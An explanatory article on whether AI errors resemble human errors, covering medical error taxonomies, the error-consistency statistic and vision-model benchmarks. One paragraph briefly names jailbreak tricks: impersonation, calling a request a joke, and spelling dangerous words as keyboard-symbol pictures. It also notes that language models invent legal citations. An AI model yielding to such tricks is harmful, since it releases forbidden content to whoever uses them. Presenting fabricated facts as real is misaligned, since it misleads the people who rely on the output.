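# Whether AI Errors Follow Human Error Patterns or Show Alien Failure Modes

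## What does it mean to err like a human?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work once left to trained professionals, such as reading scans, drafting contracts and answering medical questions, and they get some of it wrong. Psychologists, computer scientists and safety researchers compare these errors with human ones to learn whether machines fail where people fail, and whether the people around a machine can predict its failures. The answers bear on how much harm AI accidents are likely to do.

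One way to estimate that harm is to start from human experts. Doctors and engineers have hurt people while trying to help them, and there is a record of how often and how badly. If an AI system is about as good at the job as a doctor, it seems reasonable to expect roughly a doctor's share of accidents from it. The trouble is that the human record counts only the harm that remained after colleagues, auditors and patients had caught what they could. As a rough accounting:

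expected harm = errors made × share that nobody catches in time × damage per uncaught error

The share of errors that go uncaught is low for human experts partly because other people have long practice at watching them. In a hypothetical case, reviewers catch 90% of a doctor's errors but only 50% of those made by an equally accurate AI system. The uncaught share rises from 10% to 50%, so the harm is five times as large even though accuracy is the same. The inference from human experts to AI therefore depends on AI errors appearing where people expect them and in forms they can spot.

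An alien failure mode, meaning a way of failing that people do not show and would not expect from someone of the same apparent competence, would invalidate that inference. An unfamiliar mechanism does not by itself make failures unexpected. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, but she also applies the term to babies and animals, which parents and farmers predict fairly well.

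### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Much of the standard account of human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason. His interest began in the early 1970s, when a howling cat interrupted him as he made tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) reviews the memoir in which Reason tells this story. Reason did not think the mistake was random. Making tea and feeding the cat were both habits, his mind was elsewhere, and teapots and cat bowls are both things one puts stuff into. The error has an ordinary human explanation, even though it would seem bizarre to someone who saw only the teapot.

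Reason defined an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to reach its intended outcome, where chance is not to blame. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000), a report on hospital safety that leans heavily on his work, separates slips, lapses and mistakes. Bonella, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital*, interviewed 34 junior doctors whose stories supply an example of each:

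- In a slip, the plan is right and the person visibly does something else. One doctor confused nitroglycerin with nitroprusside, two drugs with similar names that sit close together in the ordering system's alphabetical menu.
- In a lapse, memory fails. One doctor forgot to stop a patient's anti-clotting treatment before surgery, and the hospital had to cancel the operation.
- In a mistake, the person does exactly what they planned and the plan is wrong. One doctor, unaware of the danger, prescribed the antifungal drug fluconazole to a pregnant woman.

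Reason thought mistakes were much harder to detect than slips, because nothing about the action looks out of place, and they can go unnoticed for a long time. They are also common. Of the 118 unsafe acts that British junior doctors described in *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* (Alanazi, Tully and Lewis, 2019), 67 were mistakes and 38 were slips or lapses. A typical mistake was giving the usual dose of a blood thinner without allowing for the patient's weak kidneys. In the Brazilian hospital, slips were the largest group. Both sets of interviews depend on what doctors remembered, so they probably undercount mistakes that nobody noticed.

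### Safeguards fitted to human error

Hospitals have built checks around these regularities, and some of the checks have numbers attached. Because attention and memory fail in a busy operating room, staff count sponges and instruments before and after surgery. *Retained surgical sponges, needles and instruments*, a review, describes an analysis of 153,263 operations in which the count flagged 17 of the 22 cases where something stayed behind in the patient. That leaves five that it missed. The count is itself a human act and fails in human ways: among 319 reports of forgotten sponges in *Retained surgical sponges*, staff had counted in 247 cases and had recorded the count as correct in 199 of them. (A collection made up only of failures will make any check look bad, but it does show how the check fails.)

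A second reader helps when two people overlook different things. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a second radiologist reread each of 99,013 mammograms without knowing the first one's verdict. Single reading found 616 cancers. The second reading found 82 more, but it also led to another 612 women being called back.

Limits on doctors' shifts rest on the link between fatigue and error. *Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (Barger, Ayas and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 2,737 first-year American doctors every month. The doctors reported a serious error due to fatigue in 3.8% of months without any shift of 24 hours or more, in 9.8% of months with one to four such shifts, and in 16% of months with five or more. They judged the cause themselves, which presumably exaggerates the increase, since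 doctors readily blame a long shift for their errors. The errors they attributed to other causes rose only modestly. Acting on the same idea, the body that accredits American residency programmes limited residents in 2003 to 80 hours a week and 24 hours a shift, plus four hours for handover, according to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*.

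Licensing exams make the boldest assumption, that a few hundred questions can stand in for a whole profession. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is acceptable for people because examiners trust that someone who has the knowledge will apply it consistently. That trust seems modestly justified. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) linked the licensing scores of 1,744 physicians to 150,907 patients and found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital.

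### The case that AI errs differently

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers tuned automatically on examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. A large language model is a trained model for text. Engineers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing (pre-training), and then to answer as a helpful assistant, often by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A reasoning model is a language model that is also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Nobody specifies in advance what any of these models will get wrong, so people discover their errors by using them.

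In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, published in January 2025, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that AI systems make a new kind of mistake, distinguished more by its weirdness than by its frequency or severity. People go wrong at the edges of their knowledge, and their errors cluster, so that one calculus error makes another likely. They make more mistakes when tired or distracted, and they often admit ignorance. Someone who is bad at calculus, for example, will tend to answer "I don't know". Language models, on this account, make errors at seemingly random times and across all subjects, so a model might be as likely to fail a calculus question as to propose that cabbages eat goats. They also state their errors as confidently as the truth.

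If this is right, it undermines each of the safeguards. If errors do not cluster, exam results are a poor guide to performance on questions the exam left out. Rotating staff to prevent fatigue does not help with a machine that does not tire, and a reviewer cannot rely on hesitation as a warning sign if the machine shows none.

Schneier and Sanders argue from examples, though, and measurements support them only in part. Wen and colleagues took exam questions that eight models from 2024 and early 2025 had answered correctly, and altered them so that none of the listed options was right. When the instructions allowed "none of the above", most models gave that reply less than 40% of the time. This fits the charge that models do not admit when they have no answer, although Wen and colleagues only expected people to cope with the altered questions and did not test them. On the other hand, García-Hidalgo,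 Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) did not find errors spread evenly over easy and hard questions. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, they gave GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models Spain's January 2026 entry exams for medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The models averaged 72% correct on the tenth of questions that human candidates found hardest, and 100% on the easiest tenth.

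Schneier and Sanders concede that a fair number of AI errors resemble human ones. Small changes in the wording of a request can change a model's answer, and pollsters see the same in people. Models tend to give names that were common in their training text, such as "America", much as people choose whatever comes to mind first. Some models retrieve facts better from the beginning and end of a long document than from its middle. Several of the tricks that get a model to break its rules are social engineering, such as pretending to be someone else or claiming that the request is a joke. Other tricks would not work on a person. For example, one group of researchers got forbidden answers by spelling out dangerous words as pictures made of keyboard symbols.

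### The case that AI should inherit human errors

There is a serious argument for expecting language models to make human errors. They learn by predicting what people wrote, which includes popular misconceptions, misremembered dates and tempting wrong steps in proofs. A model that left these errors out would predict human writing less well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the Assistant's errors should occur together in the way a person's do, so that an Assistant in the role of a careful doctor goes wrong roughly where a careful doctor would. Human raters can also reinforce human errors, because a rater who shares a misconception will reward the reply that repeats it.

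Several researchers think language models have inherited some human cognitive biases. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji and her co-authors state this thesis in the title of their paper *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026). *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces the biases to pretraining, when models learn from human text, and reports that later training shifts them.

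The weak point of the inheritance argument is how much of models' error it can explain. *CogBias* (2026), which presents a test of such biases, limits the resemblance to behaviour. According to the paper, human biases come from evolutionary pressures and limited mental resources, while models' biases come from statistical correlations in their training data. Systems that behave alike for different reasons can behave differently when conditions change. The inheritance argument gives reason to expect human errors where the training text shows how people err, but no reason to expect any particular errors elsewhere. Hardly anyone has written about being fooled by a word drawn in keyboard symbols, so there was no human reaction for a model to copy. The text also pools the knowledge of millions of people, so a model may lack the usual links between what one person knows and does not know.

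If AI systems inherit human errors, those errors will be easier to plan for because they are familiar. But the errors that remain after training by human raters will tend to be the ones the raters failed to notice.

### Four questions inside the word "alien"

Part of the disagreement comes from a word that covers several things at once. To ask whether AI errors are alien is to ask at least four questions:

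1. Do people and AI systems fail on the same items? Some overlap is bound to occur by chance, and researchers correct for it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa.
2. When both fail on an item, do they give the same wrong answer?
3. Can people foresee the failure, that is, say beforehand where the system will go wrong?
4. Can people recognise the failure once it is in front of them?

Models may choose the same wrong answers as people without missing the same questions. In the Spanish exams, the share of candidates who got a question right correlated only moderately with the share of model set-ups that did, at 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match of rankings. García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated what would happen if people and models shared a single scale of difficulty and the models were simply better, and the simulation gave 0.63. This suggests that the models and the candidates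 found only some of the same questions hard. But when the models made errors, 672 in all, they chose the candidates' most common wrong option 63.7% of the time, close to the 64.9% expected from the candidates' own choices. The result comes from one year's exams and a single run of each set-up, and the best models made so few errors that the figures are rough, but it is enough to show that the two kinds of similarity are separate.

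They also have different consequences when a person checks a machine's work. If the person and the machine fail on different items, the person can catch the machine's errors, just as a second radiologist finds cancers the first missed. If both give the same wrong answer, the error can go unnoticed because their agreement looks like confirmation.

An error can also be hard to foresee but easy to recognize, or the reverse. Schneier and Sanders mention a chatbot that advised adding glue to pizza. Few people would have thought to warn against that advice, but nearly everyone who reads it sees that it is wrong. Reason's teapot error was similarly hard to foresee and easy to recognize, although a human made it. Surgeons, by contrast, foresee that they might leave a sponge in a patient and have a routine to prevent it, but they can still close the wound without noticing. The Institute of Medicine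 warns that hindsight bias makes things nobody saw at the time seem obvious in retrospect, so a fair test of foresight has to collect people's predictions before they see the system's answers.

Suppose a lawyer asks a language model for precedents and gets back a case that does not exist, with believable parties, a real court and a plausible year. The lawyer can find the error only by looking the case up, and has little reason to do so because the draft reads like competent human work. This error is arguably stranger than the glue, since an honest lawyer who could write such a citation would be unlikely to invent the case by accident. Yet the glue is the error that damages trust. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) cites studies in which people reacted much more negatively to unnatural mistakes than to natural-looking ones. If readers grow wary mainly after errors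 that look absurd, they will be least on guard against plausible errors, which are harder to notice.

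## How can human and machine errors be compared fairly?

Researchers can compare human and machine errors by checking whether people and machines fail on the same items, and whether they give the same wrong answer when both fail. Researchers can't tell either from accuracy alone. If a doctor and an AI system each read the same 1,000 scans and each misread 100, both are 90% accurate, whether their errors overlap completely, partly, or not at all. The less their errors overlap, the more of the system's errors the doctor can catch.

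High accuracy does not guarantee that a model's errors overlap with people's. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 vision models the black silhouettes of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, bicycles and clocks, and compared their answers with those of ten people. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those 34 shared errors with the people as much as the people did with each other.

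### Error consistency

The share of items on which two solvers are both right or both wrong mostly reflects how accurate they are. Two solvers who are each right 95% of the time and make independent errors will agree on 90.5% of items. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) therefore applied Cohen's kappa, which social scientists and doctors use to measure agreement between raters beyond chance, to whether each answer was right or wrong. They called the result error consistency.

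The calculation starts from the agreement that chance would produce. If solver A is right on a share p1 of the items and solver B on a share p2, and their errors fall independently, then both are right on p1·p2 of the items and both are wrong on (1 − p1)(1 − p2). Expected agreement is the sum:

c_exp = p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of items on which A and B really were both right or both wrong. Kappa is the excess of observed over expected agreement, divided by the excess that perfect agreement would give:

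kappa = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A chance-corrected measure of error overlap is 0 when solvers share as many errors as chance predicts, 1 when they fail on exactly the same items, and negative when they share fewer errors than chance predicts.

Suppose A is 90% accurate and B is 80% accurate on 1,000 items. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If they agree on 800 items, kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A makes 100 errors and B makes 200. Of these 300 errors, 200 are on the items where they disagree, since only one of them is wrong on each. The other 100 are on items where both are wrong, so there are 50 such items, compared with 20 expected by chance.

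| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 720 | 180 | 80 | 20 | 74% | 0 |
| The example | 750 | 150 | 50 | 50 | 80% | 0.23 |
| B shares every error A makes | 800 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 90% | 0.62 |

The bottom row shows the largest possible overlap between A's and B's errors, and kappa still reaches only about 0.62, because B makes another 100 errors that A does not. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that kappa cannot be high between solvers whose accuracies are far apart. If exactly one solver is perfect, kappa is 0 however many errors the other makes.

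A gap in accuracy limits how high kappa, the measure of error consistency, can be, which makes it hard to compare people with systems that outperform them. A system that is 95% accurate cannot score above 0.24 against a person who is 72% accurate, even if the person also makes all of the system's errors. Athreya and Malladi say that accuracy and error consistency can vary independently, but that is true only within these limits. A low kappa for a very accurate system might mean that its errors are unlike human errors, or just that it makes few of them.

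Kappa is much easier to interpret when two solvers are equally accurate. Klein and colleagues imagine such a pair, in which one solver copies some of the other's responses and produces the rest independently. Kappa then equals the share copied. The researchers recommend testing each solver on at least 1,000 items, at a difficulty that gives about 75% accuracy and never more than 90%.

The number of items matters because kappa is noisy. In the example above, a 95% confidence interval around 0.23 runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.30. With 100 items and the same error rates, it would run from about 0 to 0.46, which is too wide to be of much use. When Klein and colleagues recalculated the uncertainty in a well-known comparison of 52 vision models with people, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between models did not.

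### Which wrong answer, and how hard the item is

Error consistency considers only whether each answer is wrong. A system that mistakes bears for cats can have the same kappa with people as one that mistakes bears for books, although most people would find the second error much odder. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and proposes misclassification agreement to capture the difference. The paper compares the measure to marking a multiple-choice exam. If two students keep choosing the same wrong option, they probably share a misunderstanding, which a teacher could not infer just from knowing that both were wrong.

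To calculate misclassification agreement, researchers keep only the items that both solvers got wrong and apply kappa to the labels the solvers chose. Suppose the 1,000 items above are pictures with 16 possible labels. A and B are both wrong on 50 of them and give the same wrong label on 20 of those 50, or 40%. If each solver's wrong answers are spread evenly over the 16 labels, chance agreement is about 6%, and misclassification agreement is (0.40 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06), or about 0.36.

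But this calculation leaves out most of the errors, using only 50 of the 250 items that A or B got wrong. When both solvers are accurate, there may be almost nothing left to compare. It also counts only exact matches, so if a person calls the bear a cat, a machine that calls it a dog scores no better than one that calls it a book.

A third option, item-difficulty correlation, uses a panel of people instead of one person. The share of the panel that gets an item right measures how easy the item is for people, and researchers correlate that share with the machine's success on the same item. In Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test, the correlation was 0.53 for SigLIP, an image model, and 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, though both were more accurate than the people. The measure is closely related to error consistency. Athreya and Malladi show that kappa against a panel is twice the covariance between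 the machine's correctness and the panel's success rate, divided by 1 − c_exp.

The correlation between item difficulty for people and for a machine does not depend on overall accuracy, which is useful when their accuracies differ. But it can be high even when the machine fails many items that nearly everyone gets right, because the items can still rank in the same order of difficulty for both. It is also unaffected by which wrong answers the machine gave.

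All three measures are averages, which probably matters most for accidents. Suppose five of the 50 errors A shares with B moved to items no competent person would miss. Kappa would fall from 0.23 to 0.19, a change within the sampling error. Those five might be the errors nobody is watching for, and a researcher who looked only at kappa would have no reason to suspect them. None of the measures reflects how much damage an error does.

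### Why people are the ceiling

People differ from each other in the errors they make. Among the ten people who named silhouettes, kappa averaged 0.489 across the 45 pairs and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. A machine that scored 0.45 against people on this task would be about as similar to them as they are to each other, so it would be odd to call it alien. Agreement between people is a better target than a kappa of 1, because the safeguards around human work already have to handle this much variety.

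Researchers also need the ceiling to judge whether a score is low for a given task. In one of the experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, standard image-recognition networks scored about 0.07 against people, well below the average of 0.331 for pairs of people.

Researchers need to measure agreement between human and machine errors separately at each level of difficulty. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted 65 kinds and degrees of image distortion by how far they reduced human accuracy. Under the worst distortions, people were guessing and agreed very little with each other, so a machine's failure to agree with them was uninformative. Xu and colleagues excluded those conditions. For the rest, they divided each machine's agreement with people by the people's agreement with each other.

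Two complications remain. Athreya and Malladi scored each model against the average of ten people, and an average might be easier to match than one erratic person. They checked by scoring each person against the other nine, and the mean was 0.487, practically the same as before. The other complication is the arithmetic limit from unequal accuracy. Two people usually have similar accuracies and so can reach a high kappa, while a machine that is far better or far worse than both of them cannot. Some of the distance between a machine and the ceiling may therefore be a difference in skill. (The choice of people matters as well. Untrained volunteers would be the wrong panel for a system that reads mammograms.)

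A machine that reached the ceiling might still use a different strategy from humans. Geirhos and colleagues treat matching errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. They illustrate this with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which use different methods but always produce the same sorted list, so nobody could tell them apart from their output. If a machine makes the same errors as humans but uses a different strategy, the match could break down on unfamiliar material.

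The "necessary" half also needs some care, because two solvers with the same strategy will not match perfectly if either is inconsistent. Some of a model's errors vary from one run to the next (its error-incoherence), so even two runs of the same model would not fully match.

### Were the conditions the same?

A correctly calculated kappa can still come from an unfair test. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when tested. A native speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't understand gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone argues that many strange machine failures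 could also be failures of performance rather than competence, and that researchers should equalise the constraints on humans and machines before they infer a deep difference between them.

One of his cases concerns small patches cut from photographs. People recognised the object almost perfectly until the patch shrank past a critical size, and then their accuracy collapsed. The accuracy of image-recognition networks declined gradually on the same patches. The researchers concluded that people rely on discrete visual features in a way that machines do not. But the researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. When another team chose patches by testing the machine, the machine's accuracy dropped just as sharply. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by that team, includes a case study of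 how human bias can affect the interpretation of such results.

Equal conditions did not remove every difference. The machine needed its own patches, which suggests that it relies on different parts of a picture. Firestone also describes a test that he thinks avoids the objection. Researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one version, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Blurry human eyesight could not explain this gap, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. The result shows that people and machines can differ even in a fair test, but it applies to image networks of the late 2010s and may well not carry over to current systems.

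Performance matters more for estimating accidents than Firestone's argument might suggest. A system that fails to use the relevant knowledge it has does as much damage as one that lacks it. The distinction between competence and performance is more useful for forecasting, because a failure caused by a superficial constraint may disappear when engineers remove the constraint, while a failure caused by missing competence is less likely to.

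The philosopher Cameron Buckner directs his criticism at the human side of the comparison. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability. His clearest example is the complaint that machines need far more data than people. Common sense counts a baby's ten minutes with a new toy as one example. But human vision takes in perhaps ten to twelve images a second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy from different angles, and the brain replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming. Buckner thinks a fair count might be tens of thousands of examples. (He makes a related case about adversarial inputs, where he argues that the machine's answer may be correct.)

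After the recount, humans and machines seem much closer in how much data they need. The recount is an estimate, though, and Buckner admits that it is hard to decide which features of human learning should count. The gap to explain is very large in Go. By his figures, AlphaGo played over 100 million games against versions of itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol cannot have played more than 50,000 in his life. To match AlphaGo's total, Lee would have had to replay every game about 2,000 times in his head.

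Inflated human standards are also easy to find in work on errors. Wen and colleagues never gave their altered exam questions to people, so they compared models with an ideal candidate. Buckner's objection does not apply to studies that collected human answers, such as the silhouette test. He also leaves open whether neural networks can combine ideas in new ways, transfer what they learn to very different tasks, or tell causes from correlations, and sets language aside.

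Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive scientist, raised a similar problem for language models. Earlier researchers had found that models handled deeply nested sentences less reliably than people did. (An example of nesting is "The dog who bit the cat that the boy fed barked".) But the people had received instructions and practice, and the models had not. When Lampinen put a short prompt with a few examples before each question, large models did better than the people had. He also reanalysed the human data and found that people may have started out no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

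Lampinen's result undermines the claim that the models could not process such sentences, but they still did worse without the prompt. Whether that matters depends on how people use the models. A hospital can write careful instructions once and attach them to every request, so a fair test of that use includes the instructions. Someone typing a question into a chatbot usually supplies no worked examples, so they will see the errors the model makes without them.

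## Do image-recognition systems misread the same pictures as people?

Image recognition suits these measures well because researchers can show people and machines the same pictures and have them choose from the same list of answers. In 2020, the overlap between human and machine errors was often close to what chance would produce. It has since grown, but unevenly.

Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in 2020 and used it to compare people with 16 convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the usual kind of image-recognition program. A CNN runs small filters across a picture and combines their outputs layer by layer to produce a label. All 16 networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The human answers came from an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual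 noise, and then chose one of 16 categories such as cat, car or chair. The noise cut human visual processing short, which made the comparison fairer because the networks process a picture in a single pass.

The pictures were deliberately hard to recognize. They included 160 edge images, which software made by reducing photographs to something like line drawings, and 160 silhouettes, in which the researchers filled in the object in black. Another 1,280 were cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface of another.

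On the edge and cue-conflict images, kappa between people and networks was close to zero, and networks that did better on ImageNet did not match people any better. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.080 on the cue-conflict images, slightly above the much more accurate ResNet-50 at 0.068. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, scored only 0.066 against people, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. On silhouettes, however, the more accurate networks did share more errors with people.

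In all three experiments, the networks also agreed with each other more than people did with one another. The highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks of different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Someone who knew where one network failed could therefore have predicted much about where another would fail, but knowing where people fail would have helped very little.

### Texture instead of shape

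The experiment that supplied the human answers had already suggested a cause. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used a technique called style transfer to cover a photographed cat in elephant skin. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and none of its top three guesses was any kind of cat.

The researchers repeated this with many combinations of shape and texture, and told people there was no right or wrong answer. When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time.

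Texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. One network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of a cat, still had the right label among its five best guesses for 70% of the photographs. To remove this shortcut, the researchers repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object, and trained ResNet-50 on the result. It then chose the shape 81% of the time. The network's design was the same, so most of the texture bias must have come from the training pictures.

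Texture bias would explain much of the low kappa. An unclear outline makes a cue-conflict image hard for people, whereas a texture-based network has trouble when the surface is unclear, and there is no reason these should be the same images. Edge images have almost no surface texture for such a network to use. Texture bias also fits the definition of an alien failure mode rather well. People and networks were both right about 96% of the time on ordinary photographs, and no one would have guessed from those scores that giving a cat an elephant's skin could make a network label it an elephant.

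### Does higher accuracy bring more human errors?

A larger benchmark followed in 2021. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, and ran 52 models on the same pictures. The best models now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets. The gap in error consistency remained, and whether it narrowed depended on the kind of picture:

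- On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edges, cue conflicts and blurred pictures), people were still more accurate than the models. Here a model's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly.
- On the other twelve, which included rotated, low-contrast and noisy pictures, models had overtaken people. Here more accurate models did not make more human errors.

Unequal accuracy limits kappa, which probably explains part of this split. The models' accuracy was catching up with people's on the five sets and pulling ahead of it on the twelve.

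The amount of training data mattered more than the design of the network. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, came close to people on several measures. But data alone was not sufficient, since Noisy Student, trained on 300 million pictures, had poor error consistency with people even though it was far more accurate than them overall.

Later models nearly eliminated texture bias, which makes it possible to check how much of the gap it explained. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, give these averages for the 2021 benchmark:

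| | Error consistency with people | Shape choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large image model | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP, trained on captioned pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, given blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Imagen chose the shape even more often than people did and had almost the same accuracy, but its error consistency was well below theirs. Texture bias was therefore not the only difference between people and machines.

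Other researchers had credited Imagen's human-like errors to its training as a generator of images. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. They found that simply blurring the pictures made OpenCLIP more human-like than Imagen, as the last row of the table shows. They attribute this to the human eye and the first stages of visual processing, which also lose fine detail, especially when a picture is shown for only 200 milliseconds. The machines had therefore been working from sharper pictures than the people. Firestone had warned about this kind of unequal constraint, and removing it halved the distance between the best model and people.

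Some of that gain may again be arithmetic, since blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human average. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on this benchmark is 0.674, at 67% accuracy. They think the trade-off between accuracy and error consistency isn't only a product of the formula, because a machine that outperforms people must use information that people do not. In practice, developers are unlikely to blur a system's input to make its errors more familiar if doing so lowers accuracy by six points.

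*LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark, reports similar results, with kappas between 0.15 and 0.45 for several families of models. Each picture had only one human answer, so these kappas can't be compared with the agreement between two people.

### Sorting pictures by how hard people find them

An average over 17 sets mixes pictures that are slightly degraded with pictures that nobody can make out, which is why Xu and colleagues sorted the distortions by human accuracy. In machine learning, an out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data a system was trained on, but nobody can list everything a person has ever seen. Their version for people is a score:

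score = (mean logit accuracy on distorted pictures − mean logit accuracy on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures

The logit of an accuracy *a* is ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which spreads out accuracies that bunch up near 100%. On undistorted pictures the mean logit was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If people get 60% right under some distortion, the logit is 0.41 and the difficulty score is (0.41 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −6.2. The same scale works for blur, noise, low contrast and any other distortion. People's patterns of confusion depended much more on how hard the pictures were than on the kind of distortion.

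A clustering method divided the scores into four regimes, and the researchers compared 31 models with people in the middle two. The models included convolutional networks; vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and relate every patch to every other; and vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from pictures and text together.

| Regime | How people do | Which models err most like people |
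|---|---|---|
| Reference | Nearly normal accuracy | Not ranked |
| Near | Moderately worse; they tend to miss the same pictures and often give the same wrong answer | Vision-language models and convolutional networks, ahead of vision transformers |
| Far | Much worse; their errors differ more from person to person | Vision-language models and vision transformers, ahead of convolutional networks |
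| Extreme | Guessing | Excluded |

The reversal between mild and heavy distortion is the most useful result for thinking about accidents. In a mildly degraded photograph, texture and shape still mostly indicate the same object, so a network that uses texture can make much the same errors as a person who uses shape. Heavier distortion separates these cues, and under strong blur or noise the error consistency between convolutional networks and people fell almost to zero. A buyer who tested such a network on slightly poor pictures would conclude that it fails much as people do, which would be wrong for the heavily distorted pictures on which it fails most.

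Vision transformers were often the most accurate models on clean pictures and the least human-like in the near regime. Xu and colleagues say they cannot tell whether design or training produced the differences between model families. Most of the convolutional networks and transformers learned from ImageNet, while the vision-language models learned from other, far larger datasets.

Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. In the near regime, however, several models came close in how often they gave the same wrong answer as a person when both got a picture wrong. Some distortions seem to lead both people and models to the same wrong object. Models and people differed more in which pictures they got wrong. Human accuracy also varied less across kinds of distortion, while models did very well on some and very badly on others.

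None of the 31 models was a current general-purpose system. Athreya and Malladi's silhouette test did include such systems, and four of them, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were the only models to reach the human ceiling of 0.489. This is an exception to the ceiling that Xu and colleagues found, but they did not test silhouettes, on which more accurate models had been becoming more humanlike since 2020.

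The resemblance also did not last from one version to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa, at 0.589. Its successors, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, were slightly more accurate, but their kappas were only 0.329 and 0.389. The test used only 80 silhouettes, so part of the drop may be noise. If the drop is real, people who have learned where one version of a model goes wrong may have to relearn this after an update.

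### From single objects to whole scenes

Current models also describe what is happening in a picture, which gives them more ways to be wrong. In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) tested nine vision-language models released between 2017 and 2025 on 100 everyday photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations. They compared each model's description with the best of 20 human ones.

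They sorted the errors into five types. In a detection error, the model misses an object that matters, such as a flashlight in someone's hand. In a recognition error, it finds the object but misnames it. A 2017 model labeled a doorway as a mirror, and a version of Gemini labeled a wall lamp as a second gun. In a hallucination, the model describes an object that isn't there, such as the frisbee that the 2017 model added to one scene. In a scene-understanding error, it identifies an important object but leaves it out of the description. In a spatial-dependence error, the model's description depends on different parts of the picture than a person's does.

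The four older models described the film stills worse than the lowest-ranked people did. The five newer models, from GPT-4 onwards, came close to the highest-ranked people. They did about as well on 100 unpublished pictures that could not have been in their training data. Four of the five error types had almost disappeared, but spatial dependence errors remained common.

It is debatable whether spatial dependence is an error, since the description may still be good. The measurement is also rough, because the researchers covered each third of a picture in turn and checked whether the same thirds mattered to people and to the model, so each comparison uses only three values. Still, a model that relies on different parts of a scene than people do could make mistakes when those parts change, even if a person would hardly notice.

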